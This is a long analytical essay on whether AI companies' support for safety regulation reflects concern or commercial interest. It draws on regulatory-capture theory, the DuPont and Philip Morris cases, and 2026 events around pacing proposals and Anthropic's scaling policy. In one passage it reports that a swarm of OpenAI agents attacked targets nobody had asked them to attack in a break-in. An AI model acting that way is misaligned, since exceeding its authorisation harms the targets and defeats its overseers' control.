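A company may support a strict rule because it expects the rule to hurt its competitors more than itself. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. Established companies gain more when the government keeps newcomers out than when it gives them cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who want a share. One of Stigler's examples was the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

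Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a subtler method in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule lets it raise its prices by more. Suppose a rule costs the market leader an extra $1 per customer and its smaller rivals an extra $4. If the rivals raise their prices by $3 to cover most of that, the leader can also charge $3 more and earn $2 more on each customer it keeps. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all survive, whereas a company that cuts prices to drive its rivals out of business loses money until they fail.

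Politicians need a better public reason for a rule than that some companies profit from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained where they find one. Baptists had moral reasons for wanting American states to ban Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied arguments that politicians could repeat in public. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI, with worried researchers as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers. But the bootleggers' support doesn't show that the Sunday ban was a bad idea, since they would have wanted it whether or not it reduced drunkenness.

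Companies also accept mild restrictions to avoid harsh ones. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Campaigning for a law is expensive, so if an industry voluntarily cuts its pollution enough, campaigners may decide that further cuts aren't worth campaigning for. In the American data they studied, toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, as one would expect if companies were trying to prevent a law.

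Competitors may want the government to bind them all. Companies that agree to produce less can charge more, but each is tempted to cheat, and antitrust law usually forbids such agreements. A law that limits all of them solves both problems. In 1969 the American cigarette companies offered to take their advertisements off radio and television in exchange for protection from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies had advertised largely to win smokers from each other, so the ban saved them money. It also ended most of the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been running to balance the advertisements.

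It is hard to prove that motives like these shaped a rule. Most accusations of capture only point out that a company would profit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this.

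### Explaining away

When a company adopts a safety measure, it may be concerned about the risk, or it may expect to profit, or both. Suppose that half of all companies are concerned and half would profit, that the two are independent, and that either is enough to make a company adopt. Out of 100 companies:

| | Would profit | Would not profit |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25 adopt | 25 adopt |
| Not concerned | 25 adopt | 25 do not adopt |

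Of the 75 adopters, 50 are concerned, so learning that a company has adopted the proposal raises the probability that it is concerned from 50% to 67%. If an outsider then learns that the company stood to profit, the probability returns to 50%, because half of the companies in the middle column are concerned. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, a wet street suggests rain, but much less so to someone who has just seen street cleaners go past.

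The probability returns to its starting value but does not fall below it. A company that stood to profit would have adopted the measure whether or not it was concerned, so its adoption is no evidence about its concern in either direction. Critics who treat a profit motive as proof of insincerity are also assuming that companies with something to gain are less likely to be concerned in the first place. If only 15 of the 50 companies that would profit were concerned, the probability of concern would be 30% both before and after adoption.

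In practice, a single motive is rarely enough to make a company adopt a proposal, so adoption is still some evidence of concern even when the company stood to profit. Suppose each motive leads to adoption only half the time, so that a company with both adopts 75% of the time. An adoption then raises the probability of concern to 71%, and learning about the profit lowers it only to 60%, because the profit alone might not have led to adoption. Outsiders are also seldom certain that an adopter stood to profit. In the original example, someone who is 90% sure of this should put the probability of concern at 55%.

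A company's concern is also only indirect evidence that an idea works. Suppose ideas work 60% of the time when a concerned company adopts them and 40% of the time otherwise. The adoption raises the chance that the idea works from 50% to about 53%, and the discovery of a profit motive returns it to 50%. The discovery only cancels the support that the adoption gave the idea, so anyone who thinks the idea is bad needs other evidence.

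### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, opposed most new restrictions for about a decade, although it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

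DuPont had good commercial reasons to want a limit on CFCs. Many companies could make them, and none earned much from doing so. Substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more, but hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were cheap and legal. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalled that some Europeans suspected American companies of secretly having substitutes ready. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont had used regulation as a business strategy.

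Someone who worked this out in 1986 could reasonably have stopped treating DuPont's support as evidence about ozone, but would have been wrong to conclude that the problem was invented. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and their measurements had nothing to do with DuPont's profits. CFCs were destroying ozone, and limiting them worked. According to the United Nations' 2022 assessment, the layer should recover to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

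The order of events suggests that DuPont also paid attention to the science. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its expected profits from substitutes can't have changed much in those three weeks, though its fear of lawsuits might have.

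Profit probably had more influence over what replaced CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons, some of the main substitutes, don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those back as well.

The DuPont case shows that a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. But the case is famous partly because the science turned out to be right, so it can't show how often profitable rules are good.

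### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of US cigarettes, supported the law. Its main rivals opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's best-known brand. Limits on advertising make it harder for small brands to win over Marlboro smokers. New products also needed the FDA's permission unless they closely resembled something on sale in February 2007. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the law for the sake of public health, so the law had the support of both of Yandle's groups.

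Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone read Philip Morris's internal documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). They found that the company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale, and that it hoped regulation would make it look responsible and help it in court.

Philip Morris's support for the law wasn't needed to establish that smoking was dangerous, since doctors had settled that decades earlier. It was also not much use for predicting what the law would do. Courtemanche and colleagues (2017) estimated that the law's ban on flavours such as fruit and chocolate made teenagers 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes. But Congress exempted menthol, and teenagers' use of menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes went up, which undid part of the gain. Philip Morris had backed the whole package, including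 both the ban and the exemption, so no one could have told from its support which parts would work.

### Nine hours in September

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was openly asking for regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that independent testers examine powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft.

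On Saturday 12 September, Amodei went further and called for developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress drastically since about the start of the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack in the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

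The plan had three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei asked developers only to take long enough to make their models safe, not to stop training them.

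Amodei had dismissed earlier proposals for a pause, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He could have sincerely believed this, but it also meant that Anthropic began asking for a slowdown only after it had caught up with OpenAI.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading laboratories agreed within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

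Each company had something to gain, but not all from the same outcome. A slowdown might preserve the leader's advantage or give the others time to catch up, but it could hardly do both. The companies could all endorse "pacing" because nobody had said which it would do. Two months later, Leicht (2026) similarly complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is very easy to favour pacing and much harder to defend any particular way of doing it.

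They may also have wanted to prevent harsher restrictions. The congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

### What investors expected

If investors think a restriction will be profitable for the companies it binds, those companies' shares should rise when the restriction becomes more likely. Monday 14 September was a rough test of this. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that the S&P 500 closed down 0.5% and the chipmaker Nvidia 3.4%. But Roytburg (2026) noted in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that some of the biggest spenders on AI had risen that morning. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was up almost 2%,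 Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%.

The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that a slowdown might suit these companies. They were building data centres as fast as they could because the technology kept improving, and if it improved more slowly, they could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. Amazon's cash flow had surged in the same way when it stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic. The cigarette companies gained something similar in 1971, when a ban that applied to everyone released them from a spending race.

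Shares tied to other bound parties fell. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, fell 2%, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7%. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public until 2027, which may account for much of SoftBank's fall. Oil prices and bond yields were also rising. The analyst Dan Ives explained Meta's gain differently, saying that slower leaders would be easier for it to catch. Even without these complications, share prices would show only that a profit was available, not that Hassabis or anyone else had acted to get it.

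Anthropic was about to go public. According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, it was expected to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion. It went ahead with the listing that autumn, whereas Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

Dave Karpf, who studies how technology executives write about the future, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". This doesn't quite follow, because delaying a share sale makes no model safer, and Anthropic may have thought its safety work needed the money. The sale did give Anthropic a strong reason to care how investors took Amodei's essay, but it is hard to say whether this encouraged or discouraged the proposal. Investors would pay less for the shares if they expected slower growth, but more if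 they expected rules that protected the leading developer.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election trick.

A refusal would have shown much less. A company with no interest in safety would keep racing, but so might one that worried about safety and expected less careful rivals to overtake it. Anthropic had made this argument before it was under any such pressure. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. When Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks in November, Sacks kept describing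 its proposals as capture.

Sacks also disputed the risk itself, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic". He needed this second argument because the charge of capture, if right, is a reason to disregard what Anthropic says about the danger, but people would still have to judge the danger from other evidence, such as the Hugging Face break-in. By Carpenter's standard, the charge was also premature, since no policy had yet changed in anyone's favour.

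Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, had repeatedly argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading laboratories could freeze their lead. The investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, although the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term", and objected to them because "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." The calculation about explaining away has no bearing on this objection, because it concerns whether Amodei was worried, which Baker accepts, rather than what the rules would do.

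Karpf also thought that Amodei meant it, but said the same could not be said of Altman or Musk. How much a profit motive matters depends on what an outsider already believed about a company's leaders. Suppose an outsider was already 90% sure that Anthropic's leaders were concerned, with the other assumptions of the first example unchanged. The September call raises this to 95%, and learning about the profit brings it back to 90%. For a company that started at 20%, the call raises the probability to 33%, and learning about the profit brings it back to 20%. The profit lowers the probability by 13 points for the second company but only 5 for Anthropic, whose call had added less to begin with.

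Karpf's main complaint was that all the proposals benefited Anthropic, which wanted the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing it already did. Karpf would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold the industry liable for harm than have its leaders design the rules.

Amodei had answered this kind of criticism in August, during an argument with Baker that Fortune (2026) covered. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The government testing that Anthropic favoured would be more rigorous for the best models. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would hold back the most advanced models and let the companies behind them catch up. "This hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and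 helps challengers", Amodei concluded.

If that describes the rules accurately, the charge of capture mostly fails, at least in Stigler's sense of keeping newcomers out. But it describes intentions, and much depends on where the rules draw the line between a leader and a challenger.

### A slowdown as a cartel

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. They claimed that the four developers had agreed, largely on 12 September, to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

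The plaintiffs objected to competitors settling AI safety rules among themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" between for-profit companies governed its safety. The plaintiffs did not mind the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Felstead had explained the legal difficulty in June. American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification, and an agreed pause looks a lot like one. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk, because it has agreed to nothing. But features that would make a joint pause trustworthy, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also prove there was an agreement. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. The Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' defence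 that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that there was no need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

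The lawsuit also assumes a slowdown, for which there was little evidence. Luria noted in September that the companies had announced no halt to training, and added, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." By November, ABC News reported, Anthropic had sped up.

Felstead's cleanest solution was for Congress to order developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But an industry that wanted a cartel would like the same arrangement, because the government would punish anyone who cheated. We can therefore infer little about a slowdown's purpose from its legality. The conditions for ending it would be more informative, because companies in a cartel want output to stay low, whereas a safety rule should let a developer go ahead once its safeguards pass the agreed tests.

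### The second round

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the same companies asked for limits again within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks since the first essay (*AI leaders beg*, 2026), though the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

This time the requests were more specific. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training as well as releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis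 endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

The second round added little evidence that these executives were worried, since they had said so in September. It was more useful for judging their commercial interests, because outsiders can tell, at least roughly, who bears the costs of a 90-day wait.

### Who would pay for each measure

| Measure | Who would pay most | Whose position it would protect |
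|---|---|---|
| Audits and embedded evaluators | The smallest companies covered, relative to their revenue | Large developers, and Anthropic in particular |
| Testing before release | Leaders only, if the threshold is high; challengers too, if it is low | Leaders, if the threshold is low |
| Speed limits | Developers whose own AI speeds up their research most | Leaders if everyone slows equally, challengers if only leaders slow |
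| Rules for open models | Makers and users of open models | Developers that sell access to closed ones |

Audits cost much the same for a large company as for a small one. Sacks wrote of Amodei's November plan that "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 20% from one with $100 million. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, as SB 53 does, removes the heaviest burdens, but a company just above that threshold would still pay about 4%, or 40 times the larger developer's share. Anthropic would also have a head start because it has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

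Karpf expected the evaluators to achieve little, because they would earn a fraction of what the engineers around them earned and would eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspected. Karpf compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. If Karpf is right, the measure would do little for safety, but it would also handicap Anthropic's rivals less than Karpf's other complaint implies. Those rivals might worry more about their secrets. Olson reported that critics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, and think competitors would find them unacceptable.

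The effect of a testing requirement depends almost entirely on its threshold. The bill that Anthropic circulated in October treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models. Sacks warned, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He estimates in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that leading models use about 100 times as much computing. A start-up that now trains with a tenth of the threshold and doubles its computing every year would cross the threshold in less than four years.

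SB 53 sets its computing threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The bill's lower threshold is therefore the strongest part of Sacks's case, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim to favour challengers unless the bill also exempts companies with little revenue. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared this kind of rule-making to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could afford to sell generic drugs. But a low threshold can also have an honest purpose. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. A campaigner trying to prevent a disaster might therefore choose 10²⁵, as might a company trying to burden start-ups.

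Gurley's charge and Amodei's reply conflict most directly over speed limits, where Gurley is right about a law that slows everyone and Amodei about one that slows only the leader. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and everyone improves at the same rate. If a law halves everyone's speed, the follower needs six months to reach the point where the leader is today, so the lead doubles in calendar time. If the law halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up in six months. The law would then bind both of them, so the follower would struggle to pass the leader. Even Amodei's version would therefore protect a leader from falling behind rivals that obey the law, which would benefit a company unsure of staying ahead.

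The proposed waiting period lies between the two. With a 90-day wait, a developer that produces a new generation of models every 90 days would take up to twice as long, and one that takes a year would take at most a quarter longer. The rule would therefore be hardest on the developers that benefit most from AI-assisted research, probably including Anthropic. But Amodei promised in the September essay that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, supporting it is not much of a sacrifice. Anthropic is also asking for a law much stricter than the limit it accepts alone, a voluntary wait of only 14 days.

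The leading companies benefit most clearly from rules for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open models are generally cheaper, and some American companies use them to avoid depending on the frontier developers. Chinese start-ups made most of the best ones, and Olson expected that any serious attempt to control AI could end in restrictions on these models. Amodei's plan would also keep the American export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. However, Amodei says pacing would help open models catch up, and he supports testing them only as they approach the frontier, which is milder than a ban.

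These rules also have a serious safety argument behind them, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and those people may remove its safeguards. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to back the rules even if that argument were wrong, so its backing is hardly evidence for them. Better evidence would come from removing the safeguards from downloadable models and measuring how much the models then help someone planning an attack.

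## What developers did after adopting

Most of the evidence so far comes from when a developer accepts a proposal, but what it does afterwards is a further test. Companies that believe in a measure should mostly carry it out, so if those that sign a promise behave no better than those that don't, signing is weak evidence of belief. By 2026 the oldest promises were old enough for outsiders to check some of them, although the companies control most of the information needed for a proper check.

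### The 2023 promises to the White House

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more had joined by the following July. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models in search of flaws and whether it advanced AI safety research. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

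The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only that July. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all six had signed in the first round. It is therefore hard to tell whether early signers scored higher because they were more committed or just because they were large companies with more staff to write documentation.

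Companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights. The three questions were whether a company described its security practices, had a programme for catching insiders who might steal the weights, and limited which employees could access the weights. The average score was 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points. Five companies earned those 8 points between them, and the other eleven scored zero.

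This is the pattern to expect if developers keep the easy promises and neglect the expensive ones. Protecting weights from theft costs a lot and customers never see it, whereas most of these companies would have done some safety research anyway. But there are other explanations. A company may have excellent security and keep the details private so as not to help attackers, and the signatories had never promised to publish their security arrangements. Some signatories had few models of their own to protect. Meta, which scored zero, releases many of its models' weights publicly, and the commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights. A better test would compare promises that are equally visible to outsiders but differ in cost.

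Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. They recommended that companies report after six months on what they had done, partly to show whether they had changed anything. Without that information, OpenAI's 83% could mean that it kept its word, or that the White House had asked for things OpenAI was already doing. Von Stein raised the same problem about countries that signed the International Monetary Fund's treaty.

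### Scoring the frameworks

At least part of the 2024 Seoul pledge is easier to check, because it required each company to publish a framework. By December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. The other eight had not, although this part of the pledge required only a written document.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI graded those twelve documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

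The gap between 35% and 52% is more damaging than the gap between either score and 100%. Some company's framework already included each practice behind the 52%, so the other companies can't easily argue that no company could accept it. Falling short of 100% partly reflects a disagreement about whether AI developers should manage risk the way nuclear plants do. For example, developers almost never gave a number for how much risk they would accept, and some would answer that the science doesn't yet support one.

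These grades apply to documents, and a company can neglect an excellent framework or behave better than a poor one requires. Disputes about conduct have been harder to settle. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Each side had a case, because the pledge called for openness about testing but set no date for publishing the results.

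### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of any framework. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions as of July 2026, five of them from February 2026 or later.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It came closest to having to pause in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Those safeguards were ready, so Anthropic switched them on and did not have to pause. In this case, it did what it had said it would, at some expense.

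Besides the filters, ASL-3 required security strong enough to stop many kinds of thief from taking the weights. But on 14 May, eight days before it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed this requirement so that it no longer covered theft by insiders who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued in 2023 that companies should face consequences for weakening their policies, pointed out the change on LessWrong. Anthropic met the standard in full, as amended. Security of the weights was also the weak point in the White House scores, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

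Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The company had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now separated what it planned to do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It also published a roadmap of goals for safety work and said it would grade its own progress, but it described the goals as "not hard commitments".

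Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had also expected that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the company could persuade governments to act by showing them the evidence. But it found that the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anybody, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

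The company had also considered defining the two highest safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that decision, because if it had quietly loosened the requirements, it could have kept advertising a promise to pause, and outsiders would have learned less than they did from its open withdrawal.

Critics had good replies. Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, and it conceded that the situation it feared, of pausing while reckless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Competition was also already familiar by 2026, since everyone in the 2023 dispute over scaling policies had taken it for granted. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change was understandable, but he worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually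 and never reach a point that set off an alarm.

In place of the lost promise, Anthropic agreed to give outsiders more information. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. It also promised to follow the stricter industry list whenever it could be confident that the other relevant developers were doing so.

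### Thresholds that kept moving

Later versions rewrote the thresholds. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, or the company expected it to, for reasons that plausibly included automation. The new wording is more exact, and including expected progress makes the threshold easier to reach.

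The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons seems to have moved the other way. In February it covered models that could "significantly help" a team with some resources and expert backing. By July it covered only models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The July wording is also more exact, but a model could give significant help long before it could replace such a specialist. The developer bound by a threshold can choose how to clarify it, and an outsider can't tell from the text whether a change reflects better science or a model that was getting close to the threshold.

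Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rated the risk from automated R&D as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on those it had.

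Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would then have had to show that it had the matching safeguards or stop. Its recommendations for the industry at this level include protecting models from the best-resourced states and from a company's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse full records of its AI development, test its models and defences, and publish the results. It delayed its next training run by six weeks, although the policy did not require this.

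### OpenAI's way out

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, came out ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before lowering them, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

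A footnote in Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This is hard to reconcile with the company's later description of the old policy as a promise that applied regardless of what rivals did.

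A promise with an exit like this is weaker from the start, because one careless competitor can release the company from it. But it is easier to believe than an absolute promise that the company would probably abandon under pressure, and outsiders can check whether the stated condition has been met. Both of these exits required a rival to do something reckless first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy went further than either because it had no such condition.

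### What a reversal shows

A developer may withdraw a promise because it never meant to keep it, because it met circumstances it hadn't foreseen, or because no company could keep such a promise for long while its competitors hadn't made it.

Breaking a promise is weaker evidence of a developer's insincerity when more sincere developers would also have broken it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 sincere and 100 insincere developers each promise to pause. If 40 of the sincere ones and 80 of the insincere ones later break the promise, the probability that a developer who broke it was insincere is 67%, up from 50% beforehand. If competition is so fierce that 90 of the sincere ones and 95 of the insincere ones break it, the probability rises only to 51%.

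If the design was unsustainable, then the company is largely excused for breaking its promise. But this weakens any argument that cites the adoption in the proposal's favour, because even a sincere developer would probably have broken the promise.

Some kinds of evidence could distinguish the explanations:

| Evidence | Never meant it | Circumstances changed | Nobody could keep it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
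| Private plans from 2023 | Staff expected to drop the promise | Staff prepared for a pause | Staff prepared, but doubted that they could pause alone |
| Timing of the withdrawal | When the promise starts to cost something | After a specific outside event | When the company sees what keeping it would cost |
| Response if rivals accept the same limit | The company finds a new objection | Depends on what changed | The company accepts the limit |
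| Similar promises elsewhere | Sincere companies keep theirs | Companies facing the same event also withdraw | Almost every company withdraws or adds an exit |

Anthropic's internal plans from 2023 would be the best evidence, but they are not public. The remaining evidence slightly favours the last explanation. Under the same policy, Anthropic built and ran expensive filters that an insincere developer would have tried to avoid. OpenAI added an exit clause before it needed one. In September 2026 Amodei asked for limits on every leading developer, as one would expect from a company willing to slow down but not alone. But an insincere company could have made the same request, knowing that the others might never agree on terms. Anthropic's conditional promise will be properly tested if rivals accept strict limits.

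The political climate changed after 2023, which probably played some part. But METR had written at the outset that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and a company that relied on governments to act before it had to keep the hard promises was taking a known gamble.

The winter delay complicates the claim that no company can pause alone, because Anthropic then did so for six weeks. The delay suggests that one firm can sustain a short pause, at least when it is ahead or when its rivals are also losing time. Nobody has tried a long pause like the one in the original policy, which would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

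### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

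They agreed to four steps, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes as layers:

1. Internal controls on the company's models.
2. Internal monitoring, by staff with enough authority to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
3. An independent outside auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of the company's board, which reads the reports of the internal and external reviewers.

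There was no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it, and that Trump instead called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they also have a reason to keep quiet, since an accident at one company damages the reputation of them all, as the chemical industry found after Bhopal.

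The accord did not address the speed of AI development, the subject of Amodei's essay, so a company could follow all four steps and still develop models as fast as it liked. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

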